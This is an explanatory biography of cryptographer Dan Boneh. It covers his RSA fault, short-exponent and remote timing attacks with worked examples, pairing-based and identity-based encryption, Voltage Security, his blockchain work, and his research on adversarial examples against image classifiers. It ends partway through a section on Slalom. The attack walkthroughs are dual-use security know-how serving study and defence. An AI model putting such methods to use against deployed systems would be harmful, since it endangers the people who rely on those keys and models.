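# Dan Boneh: from cryptography to AI security

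## Princeton, Stanford and the early attacks on RSA, 1995 to 2003

Dan Boneh is a cryptographer at Stanford University who designs encryption and signature schemes and also breaks them. Stanford's *School of Engineering* lists him as Cryptography Professor and Professor of Electrical Engineering. He heads the applied cryptography group and co-directs the computer security lab. He made his name with the constructions in pairing-based cryptography that he developed from 2001 onwards. Before that, he worked on several attacks on RSA, which web browsers and servers used to protect their traffic. His research extended to the security of machine learning from 2017, and to measuring how well AI agents (language models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps) can hack from 2024. In December 2026 he was in a group of cryptographers reviewing code-breaking results that AI had found.

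The early attacks are relevant to AI security because both fields rely on systems that have not been proved secure. Nobody has proved that RSA is hard to break, and people trust it because many able researchers have tried to break it and failed. Developers of AI models likewise have no proof that a model will resist a determined attacker, and they find its weaknesses largely by attacking it.

### From Princeton to Stanford

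Boneh earned a first degree in computer science at the Technion in Israel, according to Design World's *Stanford scientist recognized for cryptography innovations*, and then a master's degree and a doctorate at Princeton. Richard Lipton, a theoretical computer scientist, supervised the doctorate. In *Cryptography Is Dead?*, a report on a conference panel, Lipton (2013) admitted to bias about Boneh, "an ex-graduate student of mine".

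Boneh's thesis, *Studies in Computational Number Theory with Applications to Cryptography* (1996), is mainly about proving that protocols are secure. Part of it concerns the Diffie–Hellman protocol, which lets two people agree on a secret number over a line that others overhear. Boneh showed that a small portion of that secret, about √(log p) bits where p is the prime the protocol uses, is as hard to compute as the whole. For a 1,024-bit prime, that is about 32 bits. The last chapter covers fingerprinting digital data, which means marking each copy of a file so that its owner can trace a leak.

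Boneh joined Stanford in 1997, according to the university's *Dan Boneh* biography. In 1999 he received fellowships for young researchers from the Sloan and Packard Foundations. The Packard award, which he received as an assistant professor, was worth $625,000, according to Stanford Magazine's *Head of the Class* (2000).

### Public keys, signatures and RSA

In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message or check a signature with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt or sign. A digital signature is a number that the holder computes from a message and the private key. It shows that the message came from the holder and has not changed since.

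RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Len Adleman introduced in 1977, is a public-key system whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number into its two primes. The owner of a key picks two large primes, p and q, and publishes their product N and a number e. The owner keeps a second number, d, secret, chosen so that e × d leaves remainder 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). To sign a message x, the owner computes S = x^d mod N, where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. Anyone can check the signature by computing S^e mod N, which should equal x. An attacker who factors N can work out d and sign anything in the owner's name.

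Researchers use cryptanalysis, the study of how to break cryptographic systems, to learn which systems deserve trust. In *Twenty Years of Attacks on the RSA Cryptosystem*, Boneh (1999) concluded that none of the known attacks was devastating and that they "mostly illustrate the dangers of improper use of RSA". Factoring a well-chosen RSA modulus remained infeasible. But RSA can be slow because it involves raising numbers of several hundred digits to powers of the same size, so engineers look for shortcuts. Boneh's own attacks from these years all exploit such shortcuts.

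### The fault attack

Boneh spent part of 1996 as a research scientist at Bellcore, a telecommunications research company. That September, the company announced an attack by Boneh, Lipton and Richard DeMillo, the head of one of its laboratories. Bellcore's *Now, Smart Cards Can Leak Secrets* (1996) credits Lipton with the key observation that a device may leak information about its secrets when it makes a mistake in a calculation. The formal paper, *On the Importance of Checking Cryptographic Protocols for Faults* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 1997), appeared at a conference the next year.

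The shortcut uses the Chinese Remainder Theorem. A device computes x^d modulo p and modulo q, then combines the two results to get the signature, x^d mod N. The numbers and the exponent are half as long in each computation, so the whole signature takes a quarter of the time it would take to compute directly modulo N.

A example with small numbers illustrates the attack. Let p = 11 and q = 17, so that N = 187, and let e = 3. Then (p − 1)(q − 1) = 160, and d = 107, because 3 × 107 = 321 = 2 × 160 + 1. To sign the message 2, a smartcard computes 2¹⁰⁷ modulo 11, which is 7, and modulo 17, which is 8. The only number below 187 that leaves both remainders is 161, so 161 is the signature, and 161³ mod 187 = 2.

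Now the card signs the same message again, but a dip in the power supply disrupts the second half of the calculation, and the card gets 9 instead of 8 modulo 17. It combines 7 and 9 into the faulty signature 128. The attacker subtracts this from the correct signature, 161, and gets 33. Both signatures leave the remainder 7 modulo 11 but they differ modulo 17, so 33 must be a multiple of 11 and not of 17. The greatest common divisor of 33 and N = 187 is therefore 11, and the attacker has factored N.

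Euclid's algorithm finds greatest common divisors quickly even when the numbers have hundreds of digits, so a longer key gives no protection. The attack works with any error that affects only one of the two halves. Arjen Lenstra soon noticed that an attacker who knows the message does not need the correct signature. In the example, 128³ mod 187 = 134, which differs from the message 2 by 132, and the greatest common divisor of 132 and 187 is again 11.

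Other systems took more faults to break. The journal version, *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 2001), estimates that an attacker would need about 1,000 faulty signatures against RSA without the Chinese Remainder shortcut. For Fiat–Shamir and Schnorr, two protocols with which a device proves its identity, the estimates are about 10 and about 10,000 faulty runs. The original method did not work against secret-key ciphers, in which both sides hold the same key, as Boneh said in the 1996 announcement. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir then found a different fault attack for those ciphers.

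It was less clear whether anyone could carry out the attack on a real card. Bellcore had tested it only in hypothetical calculations, and in 2001 Boneh and colleagues still called their attacks theoretical. They thought the sensors in most smartcards probably made useful faults too expensive to be worth causing. Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn were more worried. In *Improved Differential Fault Analysis* (1996) they pointed out that nobody had yet demonstrated random single-bit errors caused by radiation, but that attackers could already use glitches to make a processor execute faulty instructions. The single-bit assumption matters for the slower attacks, but the attack on the Chinese Remainder shortcut works without it, which makes that attack the most serious. It can also work without deliberate tampering, since one chance computer error in a security certificate could reveal the private key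 of the authority that issued it.

The simplest remedy is for the device to check each signature before releasing it. The check takes little computation when e is small, as in the example, and Shamir devised a fast one for larger values of e. Adding fresh randomness to each message before signing also stops the attack. Boneh and colleagues concluded more broadly that "a pure mathematical analysis of a cryptographic algorithm is insufficient" and that someone must also examine the implementation.

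### Short private keys

Another way to speed up RSA is to choose a small d, because the time to sign grows with the length of d. Boneh estimated that with a 1,024-bit N, a small d could make signing at least ten times faster, a large saving on a smartcard. Michael Wiener had shown in 1990 that this is unsafe when d is below roughly N^0.25, or 256 bits for an N of that size. Nobody improved on that limit until 1999, when Boneh and Durfee's *Cryptanalysis of RSA with Private Key d Less than N^0.292* raised it to N^0.292, or about 299 bits.

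Their attack starts from the equation that ties the two exponents together:

e × d + k(A + s) = 1, where A = (N + 1)/2 and s = −(p + q)/2.

The attacker knows e and A. Modulo e the first term vanishes, leaving k(A + s) ≡ 1 (mod e), where the unknowns k and s are both small compared with e. Boneh and Durfee turned this relation into many polynomials that share the same solution modulo a power of e. They treated the coefficients as points in a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions, and used the standard LLL algorithm to find short vectors in it, which correspond to polynomials with small coefficients. At the solution, the value of such a polynomial is a multiple of the power of e but smaller than that power, so it must be zero. Two such polynomials give two ordinary equations for k and s, and s gives p + q, from which the factors of N follow.

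Boneh and Durfee could not rule out that the two polynomials share a common factor, in which case the equations would not determine the answer. They therefore presented the attack as a heuristic, not a theorem, though it never failed in their experiments. On a 400 MHz processor, it took 45 minutes to break a 1,000-bit key with d near N^0.265, and two hours to break a 10,000-bit key whose d was 50 bits longer than Wiener's limit.

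In practice the result rules out using a short d to make RSA faster, and it makes even a d just above the limit risky. Boneh and Durfee thought the exponent 1 − 1/√2 was too unnatural to be the final answer. They believed the true limit was N^0.5, which would make any d below 512 bits unsafe for a 1,024-bit N. They also weakened one of Wiener's suggested countermeasures, which was to keep a short d but publish a very large e. Wiener's attack fails once e is larger than N^1.5, but the new attack works until e reaches N^1.875. Ordinary RSA keys, with a random d about as long as N, are unaffected.

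### Timing a web server

The fault attack was a model that its inventors had not tried on hardware, and Boneh and Durfee tested their attack on keys they had generated for the purpose. The next attack targeted software that websites were running. Paul Kocher had shown in 1996 that the time a device takes to do its calculations can reveal its private key, but researchers had applied the idea only to hardware such as smartcards. The general belief was that a web server's many other processes would mask the timing differences. Kocher's original method also failed against RSA with the Chinese Remainder shortcut.

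David Brumley and Boneh tested that belief on OpenSSL, the most widely used open-source library for SSL, the protocol that then secured web connections. They published the results in 2003 in *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical*. For the experiment on their larger network, they set up an Apache web server with OpenSSL 0.9.7 in a building about half a mile from the attacking machine, with three routers and several switches in between.

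During the opening exchange of an SSL connection, the client normally sends an encrypted random value. An attacking client instead sends a number g that it has chosen. The server decrypts g, finds the result invalid and ends the exchange with an error message. The attacking client measures only how long the reply took.

That time depends on how close g is to a multiple of one of the secret primes. OpenSSL computes remainders with Montgomery reduction, a fast method that sometimes needs an extra subtraction. The probability of this subtraction is (g mod q)/2R, where R is a fixed power of two. It rises as g approaches q from below and drops sharply once g passes q, so decryption should be slower just below q than just above it. A second shortcut has the opposite effect. OpenSSL multiplies numbers of equal length by a quick method and numbers of unequal length by a slower one, and just above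 q the remainder is short, so OpenSSL uses the slower method. Which effect is larger depends on the bit and on the machine, but the attack works with a difference in either direction, as long as it is measurable.

Brumley and Boneh used that difference to find q one bit at a time. An attacker who already knows the first few bits times two guesses, one with the next bit set to 0 and one with it set to 1. If the times differ widely, q lies between the guesses and the bit is 0. If they are close, both guesses lie below q and the bit is 1. Once the attacker has half the bits of q, they can compute the rest using a method by Don Coppersmith, whose work Boneh and Durfee had also built on.

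Network noise made single measurements useless, so for each guess the client timed 400 neighbouring numbers, seven times each. With two guesses for each of 256 bits, that comes to 1,433,600 queries. A typical attack took about two hours to recover the server's 1,024-bit private key. Brumley and Boneh tried several randomly generated keys and recovered every one, though one key needed 800 neighbouring numbers for some bits.

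The realistic attacker was someone nearby, such as another customer of the same hosting centre. Brumley and Boneh did not show that the attack works from anywhere on the internet. CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to software flaws, noted that the network delay must vary by less than a millisecond and that a server is easier to attack when it is quiet. The vendor SSH Communications Security added that the server must keep accepting connections from a client whose attempts always fail. Brumley and Boneh also showed that the attack works between two programs on one computer, and between two virtual machines that are supposed to be isolated from each other.

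A defence called blinding already existed. Before decrypting g, the server picks a random number r, decrypts r^e × g instead, and divides the result by r. The answer is the same, but the attacker cannot predict the number being decrypted, so the timing reveals nothing useful. OpenSSL 0.9.7 offered blinding as an option, but common applications left it off. On 17 March 2003 the project issued a patch that switched it on by default. OpenSSL's *Timing-based attacks on RSA keys* (2003) put the performance loss at a few percent and warned that the flaw affected almost all Apache servers that used SSL. OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote login, extended its use of blinding as a precaution, although there was no evidence that its protocol was vulnerable.

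Brumley and Boneh advised developers not to rely on timing tests to show that their software was safe. When they added six instructions that do nothing to a test program, the time difference for one bit changed from negative to positive. Their small patch to speed up OpenSSL's check for faulty decryptions, the safeguard against the 1997 attack, also changed the timings. Because a library can pass a test and become vulnerable with the next update, they preferred a defence like blinding that does not depend on the details of the code. However, blinding RSA did not protect other algorithms. Billy Brumley described to Threatpost (2011) another timing attack, on OpenSSL's elliptic-curve code, that worked between two machines on a local network.

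## Pairing-based cryptography, Voltage Security and blockchains, 2001 to 2023

Before Alice can send Bob a message encrypted with public-key cryptography, she has to obtain his public key and make sure it is really his. Web browsers rely on certificates for this, in which an authority signs a statement that a key belongs to a name. In 1984 Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, asked whether Bob's name could serve as his public key.

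Shamir's *Identity-Based Cryptosystems and Signature Schemes* compared identity-based cryptography to an ideal mail system, in which knowing someone's name and address is enough to send them a message that only they can read. Shamir found a signature scheme that worked this way but no encryption scheme, and he encouraged readers to look for one. RSA could not provide one. If all users share one modulus N, anyone who holds a matching pair of encryption and decryption exponents can recover the system's secret, the factors of N. If each user's modulus is derived from their name, even the authority that issues the keys cannot factor it to compute the private key.

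Researchers made several proposals over the next 17 years, but Boneh and Matt Franklin, of the University of California, Davis, judged none fully satisfactory in *Identity-Based Encryption from the Weil Pairing* (2003). Some failed when users pooled their keys, and others needed tamper-resistant hardware or a long computation for every key. Boneh and Franklin had presented their own solution at a conference in 2001, using a mathematical tool called a pairing.

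### Pairings

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + 1, with x and y taken modulo a large prime. A simple rule adds two points on the curve to give a third. Adding a copies of a point P gives the point aP, which is quick to compute even when a is enormous. Nobody knows an efficient way to recover a from P and aP on a well-chosen curve. The points form a group of some order q, so qP is the group's zero element and multipliers only matter modulo q.

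A pairing e is a map that takes two points and returns an element of a different group, with the property that

e(aP, bQ) = e(P, Q)^(ab).

Someone who sees aP and bP can add them to get (a + b)P, but has no known way to get abP. The pairing multiplies a and b in the exponent of its result. It can do this only once, because the result is not a point on the curve and cannot be used as an input to the pairing.

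Cryptographers first saw pairings as a weakness. Bristol Cryptography Blog's *Godel prize goes to tripartite pairing* (2013) recounts that they realised early on that elliptic curves with an easily computed pairing were weaker than others. Such a pairing moves the problem of finding a secret number a from the points P and aP on the curve into an ordinary finite field, where better methods may exist. In 2000 the French cryptographer Antoine Joux used a pairing to let three people agree on a shared secret by sending only one message each. They publish aP, bP and cP, and each can then compute the secret, e(P, P)^(abc). The first person, for example, computes e(bP, cP)^a.

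### Encrypting to a name

Identity-based encryption is public-key encryption in which a name or email address serves as the public key. In the Boneh–Franklin scheme, a key issuer picks a master secret s and publishes two points on an elliptic curve, P and sP. A public hash function H maps any name ID to a point on the curve. A user proves their identity to the issuer and receives the private key s·H(ID).

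To write to Bob, Alice picks a random number r and computes e(H(ID), sP)^r. She hashes the result into a string of bits, called a mask, and uses it to scramble her message. She sends the scrambled message together with rP. Bob computes e(s·H(ID), rP), and the two values agree because

e(s·H(ID), rP) = e(H(ID), P)^(sr) = e(H(ID), sP)^r.

The calculation is small enough to follow by hand in a group of order 11. Let g = e(P, P) and s = 5, so the issuer publishes 5P. Suppose Bob's address hashes to 7P. His private key is 5 × 7P = 35P, which is 2P because 35 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 11. Alice picks r = 3 and sends 3P. She computes e(7P, 5P) = g^35 = g^2 and raises it to the power 3, which gives g^6. Bob computes e(2P, 3P), which is also g^6.

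With 11 points, anyone could find s by trying every possibility. Real groups are much larger. In 2003 Boneh and Franklin suggested an order of about 160 bits, or roughly 10⁴⁸, and current systems use larger ones.

An eavesdropper sees P, sP, H(ID) and rP. To find the mask, they would have to combine three unknown multipliers, and the pairing only multiplies two. Boneh and Franklin named this the bilinear Diffie–Hellman problem, which is to compute e(P, P)^(abc) given P, aP, bP and cP. They proved that breaking the encryption is about as hard as solving this problem. The proof disguises an instance of the problem as an encryption system, with aP as the issuer's public value, bP as the hash of Bob's name and cP as the value Alice sends. An attacker can learn nothing about the message without hashing e(P, P)^(abc), so the answer to the problem must be in the list of values that a successful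 attacker hashed.

The security proof assumes that the bilinear problem is hard, but the problem was new in 2001 and might have turned out to be easy. The proof also treats the hash function as perfectly random (a random oracle), which no real hash function is. Boneh and Franklin acknowledged both points. They also gave a stronger version of the scheme, which stays secure even when the attacker can obtain other users' private keys and have other messages decrypted. The British mathematician Clifford Cocks published a different solution in 2001. Its security is related to factoring, as in RSA, but it encrypts one bit at a time and produces long messages.

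Arutz Sheva, an Israeli news site, asked Boneh whether relying on email addresses was itself a security risk. According to the site, he distinguished between encryption, which needs only the address, and decryption, which needs the private key.

### The issuer can read everyone's mail

The main objection is that the issuer, or anyone else who holds s, can compute every private key in the system and read every message. Boneh and Franklin said so on the first page of their paper and called this power "inherent" in identity-based email. Rogaway (2015) made it a moral criticism in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, drawing on an argument he had developed with the cryptographer Mihir Bellare. A government could subpoena or subvert the issuer and obtain even keys that nobody has requested yet. Rogaway thought the usual name for the issuer, "private key generator", made it sound like an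 algorithm when it is an institution with power over its users. He wrote that the technology might seem "an enormous leap backwards" for personal privacy.

An identity-based issuer can decrypt old messages without leaving a trace. An ordinary certificate authority can also betray its users, by certifying a false key for Bob, but it has to do this before Alice writes to him, and the false certificate is evidence.

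One reply is to split the master secret among several issuers. In the toy group, three issuers receive the values of the line f(x) = 5 + x at 1, 2 and 3, which are 6, 7 and 8. Any two of these values determine the line and therefore the secret, f(0) = 5, but one alone reveals nothing about it. When Bob asks the first two issuers for his key, they return 6 × 7P = 9P and 7 × 7P = 5P. He then computes 2 × 9P − 5P = 13P = 2P, the same private key as before. No issuer sees the whole secret, and Bob can use the pairing to check that each one answered honestly.

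Rogaway acknowledged this option, which is in the original paper, but argued that technologies tend to keep their initial orientation. Also, splitting the secret helps only if the issuers are independent. If one government can compel enough of them to cooperate, users are no safer than with a single issuer.

The other reply is to use the scheme inside one organisation. Shamir had called it ideal for closed groups such as the executives of a multinational company, whose headquarters everyone already trusts to issue keys. An employer can often read company mail anyway, and the scheme gives it a simple way to cut off people who leave. Alice encrypts to Bob's address followed by today's date, so Bob needs a new private key every day, and the company stops issuing them when he leaves. Neither reply is as convincing for personal email between strangers.

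Bob could also act as his own issuer. Boneh and Franklin suggested that he could put seven daily keys on his laptop for a week's trip, so that a thief who stole it could read only that week's mail. But Alice would then need a certificate for Bob's public values, and Shamir had wanted to avoid certificates.

### Signatures that combine

The Israeli cryptographer Moni Naor noticed that any identity-based encryption scheme also gives a signature scheme. Only the issuer can compute s·H(ID), so that point serves as the issuer's signature on the string ID. Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, in *Short Signatures from the Weil Pairing*, developed the resulting scheme, which they first presented in 2001. The signer has a private key x and a public key xP, and signs a message M by computing S = x·H(M). Anyone can check the signature by testing whether

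e(S, P) = e(H(M), xP).

Both sides equal e(H(M), P)^x if the signature is genuine.

These signatures were about 170 bits long, compared with 320 bits for DSA, the US government's signature standard, and 1,024 bits for RSA at a similar level of security. The inventors had in mind uses such as codes that customers type in from a CD label and bar codes on postage stamps. Signing is faster than with RSA, but checking a signature is slower because it requires computing two pairings.

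Signatures by different people on different messages can also be added into a single signature of the same length, which turned out to be the more important property. Suppose Alice has the private key 4 and her message hashes to 6P, while Bob has the key 3 and his message hashes to 5P. Their signatures are 24P = 2P and 15P = 4P, and the sum is 6P. A verifier computes e(6P, P) = g^6 and compares it with e(6P, 4P) × e(5P, 3P) = g^24 × g^15 = g^39, which is also g^6. The verifier still needs everyone's messages and public keys, so only the signatures take up less space.

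Anyone can add the signatures together, including new ones as they arrive. Boneh and colleagues required all the messages to differ, because otherwise an attacker could pick a number y and publish yP minus Alice's public key as their own key. The two public keys would then add up to yP, so the attacker could compute y·H(M) and present it as a joint signature on M, though Alice signed nothing. The attack fails if everyone must first prove that they know the private key for their public key, and people can then safely sign the same message. Checking is also much faster in that case, because the verifier adds up the public keys and needs only two pairings however many people signed.

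### Identity-based encryption from lattices

Boneh and Durfee had used lattices, which are many-dimensional grids, to attack RSA. Lattice cryptography instead bases its security on lattice problems that nobody can solve efficiently. In one of these, learning with errors, someone picks a secret list of numbers and publishes many linear equations about it, modulo a prime q, each with a small random error in the answer. School algebra would recover the secret if there were no errors, but no efficient method is known for recovering it when there are. The computer scientist Oded Regev showed that any such method would also solve hard problems about lattices in general.

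In *Efficient Lattice (H)IBE in the Standard Model* (2010), Agrawal, Boneh and Boyen used this problem to build identity-based encryption without pairings. The issuer publishes a matrix that describes a lattice and keeps a set of unusually short vectors in that lattice as its master secret. Bob's name determines a second matrix, and the two matrices side by side describe Bob's lattice. With the master secret, the issuer can find a short vector in Bob's lattice, which becomes his private key. Alice hides her message among equations with errors. Because Bob's vector is short, the errors stay small when he uses it to combine the equations, so he can read the message.

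Craig Gentry, a former doctoral student of Boneh's, and two colleagues had already built such a scheme, but their proof relied on a random oracle. Later schemes avoided the random oracle by assigning a matrix to every bit of a name, which made them much slower. Agrawal and colleagues encoded the whole name in one matrix and got performance close to that of Gentry's scheme.

Their proof uses a second set of short vectors that isn't part of the real system. With these vectors, a simulated issuer can produce a private key for every name except the one under attack. It can therefore answer all the attacker's requests for other people's keys but can't read the target's mail itself, so an attacker who succeeds must have solved the underlying problem. The basic version assumes that the attacker chooses the target in advance, and an extension removes that restriction.

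The scheme also partly addresses Rogaway's later worry about subpoenas. Its encrypted messages look random, so an observer cannot tell which issuer holds the master secret for a given message. Lattices became more important as concern grew about quantum computers, which could break elliptic curves and therefore pairings. Much of post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, is now based on lattices.

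### Voltage Security

Boneh and three of his students founded Voltage Security in 2002 to sell identity-based encryption. According to Azevedo (2015), in *HP set to acquire encryption firm Voltage Security*, the company launched an early version of its email product the next year. TIME named the students as Guido Appenzeller, Rishi Kacker and Matt Pauker, and reported in an undated profile from before the sale to HP that Voltage had more than 150 clients, including banks, health-care providers and California's department of health services. Revenue was growing by about 30% a quarter, and customers could install the software in days, whereas older encryption systems took months. Appenzeller said that attackers who spent a million dollars to break into a hospital could still steal its records.

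These customers were mostly the closed organisations that Shamir had in mind, and a company that ran the system on its own premises could keep the master secret itself. By 2015 Voltage had also expanded well beyond email. In *HP to Acquire Encryption Solutions Provider Voltage Security*, Lennon described products that protected card payments from the moment a customer swiped the card, partly by tokenization, which replaces a card number with a meaningless stand-in. Six of the largest payment processors in the United States used them. Hewlett-Packard bought the company that year for an undisclosed price and added it to its security division, Atalla.

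The sale shows that identity-based encryption could support a business. But the price and the share of revenue from email are not public, so it is hard to tell how much of Voltage's value came from Boneh's invention and how much from its payment products.

### Prizes and academies

Boneh won his major prizes for his work on pairings. In 2013 he, Franklin and Joux shared the $5,000 Gödel Prize, which honours outstanding papers in theoretical computer science. ACM (2013), the computing society whose theory group co-sponsors the prize, credited their papers with establishing pairing-based cryptography as a field. It honoured Joux for the three-person key exchange, and Boneh and Franklin for identity-based encryption.

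Boneh was the sole recipient of the 2014 ACM Prize in Computing, then called the ACM-Infosys Foundation Award. ACM cited his "groundbreaking contributions to the development of pairing-based cryptography" and its use in identity-based encryption. He received the $175,000 prize at a banquet in San Francisco in June 2015. ACM's president, Alexander Wolf, said Boneh had given the field "a fresh start", according to The Algemeiner's *Israeli Computer Expert Works to Simplify Cyber Security*.

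The National Academy of Engineering elected Boneh in 2016 for contributions to the theory and practice of cryptography and computer security. The National Academy of Sciences elected him in 2023. Its entry for him lists both analysing existing systems and designing new ones, and mentions blockchains as a more recent interest.

### Blockchains

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions maintained by many computers whose operators don't have to trust one another. In 2018 Boneh and fellow Stanford computer scientist David Mazières launched the university's Center for Blockchain Research. Blockchains need cryptography for verification as well as secrecy. Thousands of computers have to check the same facts, so short signatures and quick proofs save a lot of work.

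Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, uses Boneh–Lynn–Shacham signatures for this reason. It has hundreds of thousands of validators, the participants who vote on which transactions to accept, and they vote every few minutes. Many of them sign the same statement, so the network combines their signatures and checks them together. When a validator joins, it must prove that it has its private key, which prevents the attack with a subtracted public key.

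Boneh also works on zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Schnorr's identification protocol, one of the targets of the 1997 fault attack, is a simple example. In the toy group, Alice wants to prove that she knows the private key 4 behind her public key 4P. She picks a random number, say 9, and sends 9P. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say 2. Alice answers with 9 + 2 × 4 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11, and the verifier checks that 6P equals 9P + 2 × 4P.

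If Alice could answer two different challenges for the same 9P, anyone could subtract the answers and work out her key. So someone who does not know the key can prepare for only one challenge, and succeeds one time in 11 here and almost never in a real group. The verifier learns nothing about the key, because anyone could have made up the same three numbers by choosing the challenge and answer first, then calculating the opening message. This argument assumes that the verifier picks challenges at random.

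More elaborate proofs cover almost any statement. In 2015 Boneh and four colleagues designed Provisions, a protocol that lets a Bitcoin exchange prove it holds enough money to repay its customers without revealing its accounts or theirs. The protocol cannot show that the exchange will still have the money the next day, or that it did not borrow the money for the proof.

In 2018 Boneh, Joseph Bonneau, Benedikt Bünz and Ben Fisch introduced verifiable delay functions. These functions take a set time to compute, even for someone with many processors, but anyone can check the answer quickly. They are useful for public lotteries, such as choosing who adds the next block to a blockchain. If each participant contributes a random number, the last one can see what the others sent and pick a winning number. Applying a delay function to the combined numbers prevents this, because the last participant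 has to submit a number before anyone can know the result.

Other researchers soon proposed simple delay functions that repeatedly square a number modulo N, a product of two primes. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors do not help. But anyone who knows the factors of N can take a shortcut, so the designers have to ensure that nobody knows them.

Boneh also advises a16z crypto, the blockchain arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm profits when blockchain companies succeed, so Boneh has a commercial interest in a field he studies. This interest matters more for his forecasts, such as his 2018 prediction that blockchains would become increasingly important to global business, than for his proofs, which other researchers can check.

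### Stanford roles and views on policy

Boneh's post at the Computer Security Lab is current, but he may no longer hold his position at the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, which studies technology and public policy. According to the center's *Profile*, Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, brought Boneh into a forerunner of the center in 2016, and Boneh became co-director with the law professor Nate Persily when Stanford set the center up. The profile is undated and lists a different chair from the one Boneh holds now, so it is good evidence that he has held the post but not that he still does.

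In the same profile, Boneh argued that policymakers underrate what cryptography makes possible. He said they base their policies on the assumption that "certain things cannot be done". His main example is the belief that people must hand over their data to get a good service, such as help finding a friend or navigating a new city. He thinks cryptography can often provide the service without the data.

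Prio, a system that Boneh and Henry Corrigan-Gibbs published in 2017, lets a company collect statistics without seeing any individual's answers. Each phone splits its answer into random-looking parts and sends one part to each of several servers. The servers add up the parts they receive and combine only the totals. A form of zero-knowledge proof stops a dishonest user from distorting the total with an impossible answer. Privacy depends on at least one server keeping its parts secret from the others, much as a split master secret depends on independent issuers.

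Boneh told the Stanford Cyber Policy Center that companies often leave such methods unused because they have other priorities, which he called "a failure of incentives". He wanted policymakers to use both rewards and penalties, and gave the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, as an example. Rogaway was more pessimistic about a related privacy technology. He expected efficiency, habit and the authorities' wish to hold the data to produce a centralised system almost always, even where an alternative was mathematically possible.

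## Research on the security of machine learning, 2017 to 2024

Boneh began publishing on the security of machine learning in 2017. He did much of this work with Florian Tramèr, then a doctoral student at Stanford. They drew on cryptography, testing defences by attacking them and looking for ways to check a long computation without repeating it.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. To a computer, a photograph x is a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker may change each number by at most a small amount ε. The simplest attack uses the model's loss L, which measures how wrong its answer is, and computes

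x + ε · sign(∇L(x)).

The gradient ∇L(x) shows, for every pixel, whether raising or lowering its value increases the loss. The attacker shifts each pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss, and the tiny shifts add up. If a model's score depends on 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, changing every pixel by 0.05 can move the score by 5.

This is a white-box attack because the attacker needs to know the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. A black-box attacker does not know them but can often succeed by making examples on a different model and sending them to the target, because examples that fool one model frequently fool others.

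The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with the correct labels to the training data. The strongest attacks take many steps, so they need a lot of computation for a collection of photographs as large as ImageNet. Alexey Kurakin of Google and his colleagues had therefore trained a model on single-step attacks, and it seemed to resist them well. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which Boneh wrote with Tramèr, Kurakin and three others, showed that this resistance was misleading.

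They first compared attacks on Inception v3, an image-recognition network. Adversarial training cut its error rate under a single-step white-box attack from 69.6% to 26.6%. But the error rate was 36.3% when they made the adversarial examples on a different network. An attacker who didn't know the model's parameters did better than one who did, which should not happen if the model is robust.

The model's own gradient determines the attacks it trains on, so training can reduce the loss in two ways. The model may become harder to fool, or its loss may develop small, sharp bends around each image, so that the gradient points the attacker in a useless direction. Tramèr and colleagues tested for the second possibility by taking a small random step away from the image before following the gradient. This raised the adversarially trained model's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%.

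Tramèr and colleagues' remedy was ensemble adversarial training, in which some of the adversarial examples come from other models that are already trained. The new model cannot weaken these attacks by distorting its own gradient. The table gives error rates on ImageNet with ε = 16/256. For the last column, they made the attacks with models that had played no part in the training and took the most successful one.

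| Network and training | Unaltered images | Single-step white-box attack | Worst black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

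Training on the borrowed attacks made both networks more robust to black-box attacks but slightly less accurate on ordinary images. The best model came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on defences, and most of the final entries built on it. However, the model failed against multi-step white-box attacks.

Stronger black-box attacks soon followed. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) describes an attack that fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average, using examples made on ordinary models with no knowledge of the defences. In a later revision of *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr and colleagues reported that an attack from 2020 cut their best model's accuracy to 22%, compared with at least 73% in their original black-box tests. Ensemble training still helped against the new attacks,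 but much less than the first results suggested.

The diagnosis has held up better than the defence. Tramèr and colleagues advised researchers to test every defence against both white-box and black-box attacks, because a defence that only hides the gradient can withstand white-box attacks but fail against black-box ones. They also noted later successes, including a 2020 method that makes single-step training work against white-box attacks if the step sizes are right. But the broader problem remains unsolved. *Position* (2025), a critical assessment of the field, calls progress slow even on small image perturbations and argues that the corresponding problems for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

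### Slalom and untrusted processors

People who run machine-learning models on someone else's computer may want to keep their data secret from its operator and to know that the operator ran the model they asked for. One option is a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that the rest of the computer cannot read or alter. But Tramèr and Boneh (2018) estimated in *Slalom* that an ordinary graphics processor (GPU) would run the same model at least 50 times faster.

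Slalom divides a neural network's computation between a secure processor and a GPU. The network spends most of its time multiplying matrices, so the secure processor sends those multiplications to the GPU and does the rest, which is only about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16, an image-recognition network. The secure processor then has to check the GPU's answers without redoing the multiplications.

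It uses a test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose the GPU claims that the product of two matrices A and B is C. The secure processor picks a random vector s and checks whether

Cs = A(Bs).

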